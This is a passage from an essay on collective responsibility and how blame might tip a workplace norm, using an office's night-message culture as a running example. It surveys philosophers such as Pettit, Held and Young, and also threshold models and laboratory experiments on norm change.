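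Pettit thinks the same can be true of a nation whose government commits crimes, or a church whose bishops do. Ordinary citizens and believers may have had little part in the crimes, but blaming the whole body gives them a reason to keep their leaders in check. He calls these groups embryonic agents, because they already have leaders who speak for them and whose authority they mostly accept. He extends the argument to a school group whose members hear that they will all answer for any bullying, and to a generation blamed for using up the world's effective antibiotics. He admits that such blame may not be strictly appropriate, but thinks it might prompt the group to organise against the behaviour. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson makes a similar argument for penalties on whole groups.

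Like Calhoun, who defended reproaching people who have an excuse, Pettit allows critics to blame those who don't yet deserve it. His comparison with the teenager is weakest for the largest groups. The teenager hears his parents and can decide what to do, but an accusation against a generation reaches separate people, each of whom must decide whether to start organising without knowing whether anyone else will. Giving up a norm alone poses much the same problem, although calling a meeting is usually easier than breaking a norm. Thirty pupils who see each other every day could solve it in an afternoon. People who take antibiotics probably couldn't, and it is hard to say how they would organise.

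Tinnevelt (2009), in *Collective Responsibility, National Peoples, and the International Order*, accepts for the sake of argument that companies can be responsible, but doubts that Pettit has shown the same for nations. He thinks that treating someone as responsible helps only if they already have some control. Holding a three-year-old responsible for wetting his pants may help with potty training, but holding him responsible for not being able to read is senseless. Blame can also backfire, as when parents blame a small child for harm to his siblings and he becomes even less inclined to look after them. Coercion or manipulation can leave a people with similarly little control over its government, so Tinnevelt asks why we should blame the German people for what a totalitarian regime did. He also thinks it makes no sense to use blame in this way on today's Dutch or Portuguese for the slave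 trade, since they can't control the past, though he leaves room for claims to redress.

Pettit agreed that his argument covers only peoples with some opportunity to check their governments. But he suggested that morality may need something like strict liability, the legal rule that holds people liable for some harms whether or not they were at fault. On his view, blaming people who aren't yet fit to be held responsible may be the best way to make them fit.

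Tinnevelt concludes that this kind of blame makes no sense for groups that are not even embryonic agents, which would rule out the school group. He seems right that some control is necessary, but whether the members could change the behaviour if they tried matters more than whether the group already has leaders. Pupils usually have more control over bullying in their own class than citizens have over foreign policy, even though no government or bishop speaks for the class.

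The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has also used the comparison with strict liability to defend sanctions against whole populations. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, replies that courts use strict liability mainly to compensate victims and prevent harm, and set aside the question of fault. On this view, calling a group strictly liable only means that the benefits of sanctions against it outweigh the harms. Petersson accepts that this could justify some sanctions against a nation, but he sees no need to call the nation morally responsible. Blame gets part of its force from the assumption that its target acted knowingly and willingly. If he is right, a school might be justified in telling a class that everyone will lose their break if there is any more bullying, as long as it doesn't also tell them that they are all guilty.

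### Strangers who should have acted together

Virginia Held argued in 1970 that an unorganised collection of people can sometimes deserve blame, whether or not the blame does any good. Her best-known example is a group of strangers in a subway car who watch one passenger attack another and do nothing. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid, 2016) discusses a version in which the attacker is too strong for any single passenger, but any two could stop him with a little coordination.

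Held thought we would blame the passengers for their "failure to act as a group", and that each would share the blame, though perhaps not equally. In some cases nobody is to blame for not taking the action that an organised group should have taken, but all are to blame for not forming such a group.

Schmid objects that it is hard to say what each passenger did wrong. No passenger could have subdued the attacker alone, and none was obliged to risk their life trying. Each should have tried to get the others to help, but failing to do that is an individual fault and doesn't explain the group's failure. Suppose you are on the train. You call the police and ask the other passengers who will help, and they all avoid your eye. The passengers, including you, have still failed to act together, but you deserve none of the blame.

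Sara Rachel Chant's example is closer to a norm that traps the people who follow it. Three people are pointing guns at one another in a ring, so nobody can safely lower a gun first. Nearby, a child is dying of thirst and can be saved only with the last water from all three flasks. Chant argues that the three are responsible together, although none of them is responsible alone. Schmid doubts that the example shows this, because it doesn't explain what makes the failure to save the child something the three did, rather than a result of how they were standing.

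His own answer is that a group can fail as a group if its members are aware together of what they should be doing. On the train, everyone sees the attack and can see that the others see it too. If you ask for help and another passenger refuses, the whole group has failed, including you, but the passenger who refused is to blame.

Other critics want an even closer tie between the members. Stanley Bates pointed out that the groups in Held's examples talk about what to do and have at least an informal way of deciding, so they are not random collections. Petersson imagines a person who dies trapped under a girder that any two people could have lifted. If failing to help were enough for blame, any two people anywhere would be to blame for the death. He would blame only those who could have helped and knowingly chose not to, and he suggests that what links them is seeing themselves as part of something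 that could act together.

The forty colleagues don't pass Schmid's test as easily as the passengers, who all recognize an attack within seconds. The night messages have gone on for years in a department where most people dislike them but each thinks the others don't mind. The colleagues all know about the messages, but they have no shared awareness that they should put a stop to them. On Schmid's account, it would be hard to blame the department as a group for those years. If someone raises the matter at the Monday meeting and several others admit that they agree, the colleagues will have that shared awareness, and blaming them as a group could be fair by the following month. So "We are all responsible for this" might be false when she says it, but saying it might help to make it true.

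### Blaming people for being men

In *Men in Groups*, Larry May and Robert Strikwerda (1994) argue that men in some societies are collectively responsible for rape. Unlike colleagues or passengers, these men don't share a place and can't all talk to each other. May and Strikwerda reject four other views: that only the rapist is responsible, because only he committed the act; that nobody is, because rape is a biological response; that everyone is, because women as well as men contribute to a culture that encourages rape; and that patriarchy is at fault, but no person or group is. They hold men responsible because most men in these societies benefit from rape and most are similar to the rapist.

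According to a feminist argument, fear of rape makes women depend on men for protection and limits where they can go, which can benefit even men who would never rape anyone. But benefit alone is a poor reason to blame someone. A shopkeeper benefits when a rival's shop burns down, even if he called the fire brigade. Similarity is a better reason if it means sharing attitudes that make rape more common, but then the blame is for the attitudes and should not include men who don't have them. Petersson likewise thinks that blaming groups such as "men", "whites" and "Germans" is plausible only if the members share an attitude that explains the harm, because otherwise the blame also falls on innocent bystanders.

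A comment in the same journal, *Rape, Group Responsibility and Trust* (1995), asks May and Strikwerda to clarify how rapists can be fully responsible for their acts if luck largely determines which men become rapists. If so, rapists could seem less to blame than May and Strikwerda say, or other men much more to blame.

Paul Kirby, who writes about rape in war, finds it plausible to see men as responsible not only as individuals but also as bystanders, facilitators and beneficiaries, though he criticises parts of May and Strikwerda's case. These roles are worth distinguishing because a facilitator did something that helped and a bystander failed to do something, while a beneficiary may have done neither.

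In a master's thesis, Bryant (2020) argues that all men in Canada share a special responsibility for sexual assault, insofar as it is a structural injustice, and that this gives them reason to act together to end it. Many men answer campaigns addressed to them by pointing out that not all men are violent. On this account, a man who has done nothing wrong still has the responsibility, because it concerns what he should do now. Bryant's claim is also much less accusatory than May and Strikwerda's.

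### Young's alternative to blame

The idea of structural injustice comes from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) uses the example of clothes made in sweatshops. Most of the workers are women and girls, some as young as 13, and they typically work 10 to 16 hours a day in busy seasons. There may be many companies between them and the customer. For example, the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an American importer, which passed the order to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a local contractor, which used many smaller factories, some of which gave out work to people at home. The companies at the bottom of these chains often barely cover their costs.

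Shoppers can reasonably blame the factory owners, but Young thinks anti-sweatshop campaigns resonated with people for a reason that the usual idea of blame can't explain. In her account, a structural injustice exists when many people and institutions, pursuing their own goals within accepted rules, together put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while others gain. Those who take part help cause the injustice, even though they didn't direct or intend it.

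Young proposes a social connection model of responsibility, in which everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce an injustice has a responsibility to help put it right. Unlike liability, the ordinary search for someone at fault, this model doesn't single out particular wrongdoers. Under it, background conditions that we usually treat as normal are open to question, and responsibility is mostly about the future. People share the responsibility and can only meet it by acting together, as with norms that require mass opt-in. Young also draws on Onora O'Neill, who argues that people in a better position to change things have greater obligations. In the office, the director who decides on promotions would have to do more than the newest recruit.

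It would be an exaggeration to call the night messages a structural injustice, though less of one if most of the people who lose promotions over them have children to look after. The model is still useful to a reformer, because she can ask everyone to help without first deciding who is guilty, and nobody has to defend their record before joining in.

*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* (2014) raises two objections to Young's model of responsibility. The first is that Young has found a new reason for holding people responsible and mistaken it for a new kind of responsibility. The second is that her model can lead us to play down real fault, such as that of the American electorate, which voted to continue the Iraq war when it re-elected George W. Bush.

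Martha Nussbaum made a related objection in her foreword to Young's last book. She argued that a person who has a responsibility to act but does nothing year after year eventually becomes guilty of not having acted. This seems right, and it means that people can neglect such a responsibility without blame only for a time. A campaign could therefore fairly begin by asking for help and later blame the people who never gave any.

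### Whose job is it?

If the forty share a task, it may belong to all of them together or to each of them separately. Gunnar Björnsson thinks that several people can have an obligation together without forming an agent. Roughly, an individual is obliged to do something if she would do it, in the normal way, if she cared as she should about what matters. The same can be true of several people at once. If each of the forty cared enough about the others' evenings, they would talk about the messages and stop sending them. So they have an obligation together to stop, even though the department has never made a joint decision about anything.

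The philosopher Stephanie Collins has argued that a group without any way of making decisions can't have a duty to act, because it can't act. But if only an organised group could do what is needed, and none exists, individuals may have a duty to take steps towards forming one. Once the group exists, it has the duty to do what is needed.

Holly Lawford-Smith, who takes a similar view, objects that if we say "humanity" or "the affluent" must end poverty, no individual knows what to do. If it takes three people to push a broken-down car and your two friends refuse to help, you have no duty to push alone, but you should be ready to push if they change their minds. Sometimes a demand on a group is a demand on each member. Every extra donation for mosquito nets protects someone, so "the world should give more" means that each of us should. Most norms that require mass opt-in are more like the car,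 because they work only if enough people join in.

Lawford-Smith's conditions for an organised group are easy to meet. The members need shared goals, a way of assigning roles, and a willingness to take the group's decisions into account when making their own. The forty could organise in one meeting, but their entire industry could not, so each person in it would probably have to begin by joining or starting a professional body or union.

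Before anyone has acted, Björnsson and Collins would give the forty much the same advice, which is to raise the matter and respond when others do. If the forty failed, Björnsson could say that they failed together, while Collins would say that each of them failed to help create a group that could have succeeded.

Kirk Ludwig is sceptical even about organised groups. On his account, when people do something together, there is one event with many agents, and the group is not a further agent. Saying that a company decided something is a way of describing what individuals did in roles that others accept. The workers who lost their pay rise chose their own voting procedure, so an individualist can trace the result back to them. Pettit would answer that they have an excuse, because they could not have foreseen the result, and that the firm doesn't. The two disagree most sharply about cases in which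 every individual has a good excuse. Pettit thinks the group may still be to blame, while an individualist has to accept that sometimes nobody is, and that there is only a bad procedure that people ought to change.

### Is it fair to the members?

Some philosophers think that blaming groups is unjust. H. D. Lewis called it "barbarous" in 1948 (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on collective responsibility). He held that only individuals can bear moral responsibility, and only for conduct they thought wrong. Stephen Sverdlik argued in 1987 that it is unfair to blame people for a result they did not intend, whether one person or many produced it.

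Both standards seem too strict. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a message did not intend to, and may not have thought that reading it was wrong, but most people would say he deserves some blame. Lewis is more convincing when he objects to blaming one person for what another did. Anyone who wants to blame a whole group has to explain what each member did or failed to do.

McGary (1986), in *Morality and Collective Liability*, asks when people are answerable for a practice they did not take part in. One of his examples is blockbusting, in which an estate agent sold a house in a white neighbourhood cheaply to a black family, expecting white neighbours to panic and move, and then sold their homes to black buyers at a profit. In McGary's view, a person is liable for such a practice if they knew or should have known about it, and either identify with the people who carry it on or do not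 do enough to dissociate themselves from it. He makes an exception for someone who stays close to the wrongdoers as part of a reasonable plan to prevent greater harm.

Under McGary's conditions, people are answerable for their own failure to break with a group, not guilty simply for belonging to it. McGary disagrees with Joel Feinberg, who argued in 1968 that white Southerners were not collectively liable for racial discrimination, partly because they lacked the solidarity that such liability requires. McGary thinks looser ties are enough, since even people who take no part may get security and a sense of belonging from a powerful group, and their support helps it continue. He means moral liability, and its penalties include losing other people's goodwill.

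Tinnevelt asks whether members must leave a group to escape blame or whether speaking against it is enough. McGary argues that denouncing a practice is enough only if a person can do nothing more. Usually they must also act against it and stop profiting from it. He expects more of people with power and less of those who have little control or would face serious risks. When slavery was legal in the United States, the law blocked most ways of opposing it, but opponents could still join the abolitionists.

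Suppose an office of forty people has a norm of answering messages at night. The newest recruit may avoid blame just by saying at a meeting that she dislikes the messages. The director would have to do more, such as no longer giving the best projects to whoever replies first. But the actions that free a person from blame may not change the norm. Someone could denounce the messages, turn off her phone and be blameless, while the other thirty-nine carry on as before.

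Mark Reiff, writing about terrorism, warns that collective responsibility feeds retaliation and weakens the incentive to behave well. Both effects are plausible. If people will blame me whatever I do, I gain nothing by behaving better than the rest of my group. If you punish me for what someone else did, I have a grievance, and by your reasoning I can retaliate against any member of your group.

Pettit expects members who share the blame to start controlling each other, but Reiff's argument suggests that they may stop trying to control themselves. Which happens should depend on how much influence the members have over one another, and on whether someone who behaves well can escape the blame. McGary gives members a way to escape it, so his version keeps the incentive to behave well. Pettit originally described members who don't protest as complicit in what their group does, but later called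 this wording a mistake. He now holds that members who protest still share equally in the group's responsibility, although they are not to blame for carrying out its decision. This makes his version more vulnerable to Reiff's warning. It would help if a reformer who blames the whole department said clearly what any member can do to stop being a target.

### What someone could say at the Monday meeting

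Each of these views would let a colleague say something different to the staff.

| View | What she could say | Whom it blames |
|---|---|---|
| Pettit | "The company rewards people for answering at night. And from now on I'm holding this department responsible too, so let's work out how to stop." | The company, and the department in order to make it organise |
| Held | "We all saw this and none of us tried to do anything about it." | Everyone, in different shares |
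| May and Strikwerda | "Those of us who gain from quick replies and expect them share the responsibility." | Those who benefit and have similar attitudes |
| Young | "I'm not accusing anyone, but we all keep this going, so we all have to help end it." | Nobody, for now |
| Björnsson | "It is up to us together to stop this." | Nobody until the forty have failed to care as they should |
| Collins | "Each of us should help to set up a way of deciding this." | Anyone who won't help |
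| Ludwig | "Each of us answers for the messages we sent and the pressure we put on others." | Individuals, according to what they did |
| Lewis | "If you thought this was wrong and did it anyway, you are to blame." | Only those people |
| McGary | "If you know about this and do nothing to break with it, you are answerable for it." | Those who don't dissociate themselves |

Some of these sentences would be unfair on the first Monday. The department has never discussed the messages, so Held's would blame people for failing to organise against something they thought their colleagues accepted. Lewis's would have the odd result of blaming the workers who privately objected but kept replying, while excusing the team leader who never saw a problem. Young's and Collins's would be fair to nearly everyone, and they would give the forty people something to do before the next meeting.

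If the forty then agree on a rule, the department becomes an organised group, at least for this purpose, and Pettit could hold it responsible under his existing conditions.

Most of this would be harder to say to everyone in the industry. People across the industry can't see how the others react, so an article that calls them all responsible doesn't give them the shared awareness that Schmid requires, unless it is so widely read that each can assume the others have read it too. Collins could still tell each reader to join a body that can make decisions, and Young could still ask them all to help. But an article that blamed the whole industry would also blame the people who had spent years trying to stop the messages.

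## How blame could tip a norm: formal models

Blame can be fair and still change nothing. Whether it would end the night messages depends on how forty people react to one another, and sociologists and economists have built simple mathematical models of such reactions. These models are useful for working out what would have to be true for blame to succeed, and when it would make things worse, but they can't predict what a real department will do.

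### One person in a crowd of a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied choices between two options, such as whether to join a riot, where the costs and benefits depend on how many other people choose each one. Rioting is safer in a large crowd because the police are less likely to catch any one person. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must join before her benefits from joining exceed her costs and she joins too. A few people, whom Granovetter calls instigators, have a threshold of zero and will riot alone.

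In a square of 100 people, one is an instigator, one will join a riot after one other person has, one after two, and so on up to the last, who will join after 99. The instigator breaks a window, which brings in the second person, and those two bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting. If somebody who needs two other rioters replaces the person who needed one, the instigator breaks a window and nobody follows. The two crowds differ by one person, but newspapers would probably describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

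The same reasoning works for any mixture of thresholds. Each day, everyone whose threshold is at or below the share of the group that has already joined also joins, and the process stops when this adds nobody new. Granovetter modeled crowds of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. No more than about six people rioted when the standard deviation was below about 12.2, but nearly everyone did when it was slightly higher.

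The economist Thomas Schelling built a similar model at about the same time. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his main finding was that the same group may have several stable outcomes.

How hard it is to switch off a phone at seven also depends on what others do, so knowing that most of the forty would like to stop isn't enough to predict whether they will. One mild remark could lead the whole department to stop if it persuaded the one person the others were waiting for, while a speech that brought thirty people halfway to stopping might change nothing. Real groups may be a little less sensitive to such details. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome depend less on the exact mixture of thresholds. For instance, someone who leaves her phone on a train may, for one night, bring the number of people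 offline up to the next person's threshold.

A threshold describes what a person will do, whatever she thinks is right. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom neither thought it was right to break the law nor particularly wanted to, but none of whom could say so without losing status. Whether a person's threshold is reached also depends on who has joined. Suppose she will join once half the crowd has, and 48 people out of 100 have joined. If she weighs everyone equally, she stays out. But if 15 of those 48 are among her 20 friends in the crowd, and she counts each friend double, she sees the equivalent of 63 out of 120 people joining, so she joins too. By the same reasoning, an example set by a colleague at the next desk should influence her more than one set by a colleague on another floor.

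### The night messages in numbers

The figures in this example are invented, but they make it easier to see how blame and anger pull against each other. Suppose at first that the forty are all alike. Each of them would gain something from stopping, in rest and free evenings. Call this v. Colleagues who still answer at night penalise anyone who has stopped, and k is the size of the penalty when everybody else is still answering. Colleagues who have stopped blame anyone who still answers, and s is the size of that blame when everybody else has stopped. If x is the share who have stopped, a person stops when

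v + s·x ≥ k(1 − x)

The left side is what she gains by stopping, including the blame she avoids, and the right side is the penalty. Rearranging this, she stops when x is at least

(k − v) / (k + s)

Because the forty are alike, they all have this threshold. It is also the department's tipping point. Once more than this share have stopped answering, the rest will stop without further pressure. If the share is smaller, anyone who has stopped would do better to start answering again. Let k be 10 and v be 2.

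| | v | s | Tipping point | People needed, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No blame** | 2 | 0 | 80% | 32 |
| **Blame that angers nobody** | 2 | 5 | 53% | 22 |
| **Blame that angers people somewhat** | −1 | 5 | 73% | 30 |
| **Blame that only breaks even** | −2 | 5 | 80% | 32 |
| **Blame that angers people a lot** | −3 | 5 | 87% | 35 |

If nobody minds the blame, it cuts the number of people who have to change together from 32 to 22. But people usually do mind, and someone who feels unjustly accused may get some satisfaction from answering at midnight to show that nobody can tell her what to do. Her anger lowers v in the formula, and if v falls far enough, the department is further from changing than it was before anyone complained.

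At the old tipping point, four fifths of the department have stopped, so a person who is still answering faces blame of 5 × 0.8, which is 4. Blame helps only if the anger it causes lowers v by less than that, so the break-even value of v is 2 − 4, or −2. Finding out how defensive people actually become would take experiments.

The formula also shows why the first Monday is so hard. Blame comes from people who have stopped, and nobody has stopped yet, so it has no force when the reformer needs it most. Blame from outside the department can have force from the start. If a client whose opinion mattered to the forty blamed them with a constant force of 5 from the first day, this would have the same effect as raising v from 2 to 7, and the tipping point would drop to 30%, or 12 people.

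Real colleagues differ, so suppose they fall into four groups of ten, whose members would gain 10, 7, 5 and 2 from stopping. The table gives each group's threshold in three situations: with no blame, with blame of 5 that angers nobody, and with blame of 5 that angers everyone enough to lower their v by 3.

| | v before any blame | No blame | Blame without anger | Blame with anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
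| **Keenest ten** | 10 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| **Next ten** | 7 | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| **Next ten** | 5 | 50% | 33% | 53% |
| **Most reluctant ten** | 2 | 80% | 53% | 73% |
| **How many stop** | | 10 | 40 | 0 |

Without blame, the keenest ten people stop on their own. They make up 25% of the department, but the next ten won't stop until 30% have, so the change ends there. If blame angers nobody, 25% is enough to bring in the second group, which brings in the third, and then the last. If blame makes people angry, even the keenest ten won't stop until 20% of the department has, so nobody goes first.

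Even if anger makes everyone more reluctant by 3, the ten most reluctant people are still easier to move than they were before, because by their turn most of the department has stopped and the blame is strong. The anger does its damage among the people who would have stopped early, since they would face very little blame to outweigh their annoyance. A reformer therefore loses most by offending people who already half agree with her, and a general accusation is rather likely to do this because it treats them the same as everybody else.

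### Three things a reproach might do

So far, blame has worked by making it unpleasant to keep answering. But telling a whole room "We are all responsible for this" may have two other effects.

One is that people begin to expect each other to change. Each person responds to the share of colleagues she believes have stopped or are about to. With v at 2 and no blame, all forty will switch off tonight if each leaves the meeting expecting nearly all the others to do so. Sometimes people only need to learn what others have already done. Granovetter points out that people who adopt a new practice, such as family planning, may keep quiet to avoid being known as one of a few, so many thresholds may have been passed without anyone knowing. A remark made in front of everyone could bring this out, especially if others nod. But a reproach like "everyone here answers at midnight" could have the opposite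 effect, because it also tells each listener that nobody has stopped.

The other possibility is that the forty organise. If they agree on a rule and a start date, they all stop at once, and it no longer matters where the tipping point was. Philip Pettit hoped that blame would lead groups that can't yet act as one to organise in this way.

Of the three, only making answering less attractive depends on blame. An email with the results of an anonymous staff survey might change people's expectations just as well, and an invitation to a meeting might get them to organise. So if a group changes after being blamed, it is hard to know whether the blame caused the change. The fair comparison is with a message that gives the same information and calls the same meeting but accuses nobody. Anyone who argues that the good done by blame justifies blaming people even when they have a good excuse also has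 to show that something milder would not have done as much.

### When the blame can stop

In a coordination problem, people want to do what the others do, and the difficulty is getting everyone to change at once. Answering night messages is a coordination problem when v is 2. Once all forty have stopped, anyone who started again would lose her free evenings and gain nothing, so the new norm holds without blame.

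But the blame has to continue until 32 people, or 80% of the department, have stopped answering. Suppose that the people who have stopped answering no longer blame the others once their share reaches 60%. That share is above the tipping point with blame, which is 53%, but below the tipping point without blame, which is 80%, so the department drifts back to answering.

Anger can outlast the blame that caused it. If v is still −1 when everyone has stopped, each of the forty would rather answer than not, and only continued blame will keep the rule in place. A clumsy campaign could therefore make permanent pressure necessary where a short period of it would have been enough.

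Social dilemmas are like that from the beginning. Everyone is better off if all cooperate than if nobody does, but each person gains by free-riding, which means leaving the effort to others. Giving up flying is close to a pure case. Nobody penalises the person who gives it up, so k is about zero, but she loses her holidays, so v is negative, say −3. Without blame, she will fly however many others have stopped. If s is 5, there is a tipping point at 60%. Once more than that share have stopped flying, the rest would rather stop too than face their friends' blame.

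The new norm lasts only while people want to avoid blame more than they want the holiday, so they have to keep showing disapproval of each other's plans. That takes effort and sometimes ends friendships, so everyone would prefer somebody else to do it, which sociologists call second-order free-riding. This is a good reason to look for measures that last without constant attention, such as a tax or better trains.

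The night messages may be a mixture of the two if managers reward the last person online, as Buechel's research suggests they might. If the reward is worth 4 and someone who keeps answering gives up free evenings worth 2, she gains 2 overall. The department could keep blaming such people for years, but ending the practice would be much easier if the company stopped rewarding them.

Groups also differ in how much their members care about fitting in. De, Nau and colleagues (2018), in *Tipping Points for Norm Change in Human Cultures*, modelled a large population in which the success of a practice depends on both its own benefits and whether most people follow it. When people saw a sharp line between keeping the norm and breaking it, a better practice could spread from a minority only if people gave its benefits more weight than conformity. Where change was possible, it started more slowly in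 the more conformist populations, but went faster once more than half had switched. A campaign in a conformist profession might therefore seem to be failing for years until shortly before it succeeded, and until then it would look the same as a campaign that was never going to succeed.

### "What if everyone did that?"

Granovetter took thresholds as given, but the economist Ingela Alger (2025), in *Norms and norm change*, derives them from what people care about, which lets us ask what a moral appeal could change.

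Suppose that each of the forty people loses 10 in time and trouble by cleaning up properly in the office kitchen, and that each person who does it gives everyone, herself included, a benefit of 1. Anyone who cleans up is 9 worse off than if she hadn't. But if all forty clean up, each is 30 better off than if nobody did. In Alger's terms, this is a social dilemma because the cost c is more than one person's benefit B but less than B times the number of people N.

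Alger assumes that people care about their own gains and about three other things. They care, to a degree called γ, about how well off they would be if everyone did as they do. Alger calls this concern Kantian, after the philosopher Immanuel Kant. They may dislike making a bigger sacrifice than others, to a degree called α, and may also dislike making a smaller one, to a degree called β. A person whose α and β add up to more than zero contributes when the share of others who contribute is at least

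((1 + α)c − B − γ(NB − c)) / ((α + β)c)

If someone's α and β are both 0.5 and her γ is 0.1, her threshold in the kitchen is 110%, so she will never clean up. Her threshold falls to 80% if γ is 0.2 and to 50% if γ is 0.3. If γ is about 0.47 or higher, she will clean up even if nobody else does.

If nobody contributes at first, change starts only if someone is willing to contribute alone. Alger illustrates this with smoking. As evidence mounted that secondhand smoke is harmful, some smokers concluded that they ought to go outside, and did so even in freezing weather. Others felt uncomfortable staying in the warm while their friends shivered, and followed them. This could help explain why people stopped smoking at private parties, where no law required them to.

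The model implies that a moral appeal needn't persuade everybody. It has to reach people who will act on it alone, and others may follow out of solidarity without ever accepting the argument. How much good people think the act does also matters a great deal. Alger ran the model with preferences estimated from 95 participants in an earlier experiment. When each contribution gave everyone a benefit worth 5% of its cost, 14 people ended up contributing, compared with 68 when the benefit was 15%. Few of the 95 would base their choice on what others did. Most would either contribute or refuse regardless, and those who refuse regardless won't respond to news about other people's behaviour.

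That kind of news can even do harm. Someone who cleans the kitchen because she thinks most people do may stop when she learns that few do.

The right appeal also depends on the practice. Some burdensome customs do a group more harm than good, and in the model people keep them up only because they don't want to be spared what others are going through. The people who feel this least are the first to abandon the custom. Alger's example is female genital mutilation. Answering night messages is also such a custom if it does the forty more harm than good. Then "think of your colleagues who are still up at midnight" is a poor appeal, because it gives a kind person a reason to stay up too. It would be better to ask what everyone's evenings would be like if they all stopped answering.

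Alger's model leaves out disapproval and punishment, and it treats how much people care as fixed. In the model, a moral appeal can therefore work only by changing people's beliefs about the benefits of an act or about what others do. The model supports explaining the case for change, but it can't show whether reproaching people as well would have any further effect.

### Punishing everyone so that members restrain one another

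Suppose the director wants the messages to stop but can't see who sends them. She could announce that the whole department will lose its bonus for any month when someone sends one. Teachers do much the same when they take away a class's lunch privileges because of one pupil. Liptak's *Is the group responsible for the individual's crime?* gives the harsher example of a grandmother evicted from public housing because her grandson sold drugs from their apartment.

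In "Collective Sanctions", Daryl Levinson defended such penalties without claiming that every member of the group is guilty. He argued that members are "in an advantageous position to identify, monitor, and control responsible individuals", and that the threat of a penalty gives them a motive to do it. *Strike one hundred to educate one* (Chapkovski 2021) gives several reasons why this might work: group members have more incentive to police one another, they usually know who broke the rule when an outsider doesn't, and someone who doesn't mind being punished herself may not want her friends to suffer for what she did.

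A group penalty could also create pressure to change on the first Monday, before anybody has stopped. Under the director's threat, even members who haven't stopped want the others to stop, so they have a reason to put pressure on each other.

Heckathorn (1988), in *Collective Sanctions and the Creation of Prisoner's Dilemma Norms*, modelled what a group facing collective punishment might rationally do. Its members can comply and make each other comply, revolt, or do nothing and put up with the punishment. Which is best for them depends on the size of the group and how closely knit it is, among other things.

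Size matters because a larger group is more likely to include someone who slips up. If each of the forty slips up on one night in twenty, somebody slips up on about 87% of nights. The group is almost certain to lose the bonus every month, so nobody has much reason to try. In a team of five with the same habits, somebody slips up on about 23% of nights. That is still too often for a monthly bonus, but a team that small could realistically improve. The penalty also falls on people who have kept the rule, and Chapkovski notes that this may discourage them from keeping it. His own laboratory game provided little support for group penalties.

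Close ties help a group enforce the rule, but they can also help it resist. Colleagues who like each other could agree to hide the messages from the director and turn on anyone who told her. If they came to see switching off as taking her side, the penalty for stopping would go up. If k doubled from 10 to 20, the tipping point without blame would rise from 80% to 90%. In simulations in *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms*, rewards for serving the common good sometimes led members to enforce norms that opposed it.

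Levinson's argument doesn't require the people punished to be guilty, but he told Liptak that it was "not so obvious" to him that they are "truly innocent". Those who defend group penalties often say that failing to prevent or report a wrong is close to committing it. That may be true of colleagues who had a chance to speak up, but it can't be true of a recruit on her first day. The legal scholar George Fletcher objects that even if a group is guilty, it doesn't follow that anyone may punish it collectively.

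The theory explains how group punishment could work, but people may use it for largely different reasons. According to *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens*, the idea that punishing a group gets its members to control one another explains only a small part of the group punishments the Athenians imposed. Dillbary and Miceli (2023), who set out the economic logic of group punishment without recommending it, found that the people who impose it often act from self-interest or bigotry. Even those who want to deter wrongdoing tend to discount or ignore the harm to innocent people.

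## Laboratory games about tipping and group punishment

In a laboratory, experimenters can set up many small groups, pay people according to how they play a game, and change one feature at a time. They can't rerun a real office with a different number of rebels in it. In some games, a group settles on a rule and the experimenters test what it takes to overturn it. In others, the whole group pays a fine when one member lets it down, and the experimenters measure whether its members cooperate more.

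### How many people it takes to rename a face

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same picture of a face. In each round the computer paired players at random, and both partners typed a name for the face. They each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Players saw only what their partner had typed and didn't know how many others were playing. Even so, every group soon settled on one name.

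At that point a few planted players, whom nobody could tell apart from the rest, all switched to a different name, such as "Mary", and kept typing it until the game ended. The experimenters ran the groups in pairs, with planted players making up less than a quarter of one group and at least a quarter of the other. All five smaller minorities failed. The largest was 21% of its group, and by the last round only about 6% of the ordinary players in these five groups, on average, were using the new name. All five larger minorities, which ranged from 25% to 31%, won over most of the ordinary players. In one pair, the successful minority had only one more planted player than the one that failed.

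*Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) uses a model to explain how a quarter of the players could be enough to change the name a group uses. In the model, each player uses the name she has met most often in about her last 12 rounds, a rule that correctly predicted about 80% of choices. If 25% of her partners type the new name, the chance that at least seven of the last 12 did so is about 1.4%. If 21% do, the chance is about 0.5%. A player who happens to meet the new name that often switches to it, and while she uses it, everyone else is a little more likely to switch too. Below the tipping point, these converts return to the old name faster than they bring in others. In long simulations with 1,000 players, the tipping point was 24.2%.

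The model's threshold depends on its assumptions. If players remember their last 100 rounds, the minority has to be about 40% of the group. If everyone likes the new name twice as much as the old one, less than 10% is enough. Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to be a universal figure.

The planted players were following instructions and had nothing to lose, unlike the first person in the office to stop answering messages. Nobody in the game thought that people ought to say "Mary", either. A name for a face is only a convention, and a social norm that people enforce is probably harder to overturn.

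### Groups that stay stuck with a bad rule

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, left it to the players to start any change themselves. They put 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, into 48 groups of 20 and six groups of ten. In each period the computer paired players at random, and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more by choosing blue, so every group settled on blue. Then the payoffs changed for one player after another, at random, so that they earned more from green, until all of them would have done better if the group had switched.

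The players knew from the start that this would happen and how fast, so pluralistic ignorance could not have kept any group on blue. They were held back by a penalty that both players paid if their colours differed. Each player's penalty grew with the number of people in the group who had chosen the other colour, so the first players to choose green paid the most.

The tipping point in this game, as a share of the group, is 50% minus half the ratio of the gain from green to the largest penalty. For example, when the gain was 40% of the largest penalty, the tipping point was 30%. The office formula gives the same result if colleagues who have stopped answering blame the rest as hard as the rest penalise them.

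There were nine versions of the game, with six groups in each.

| Version | Tipping point | Groups that changed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
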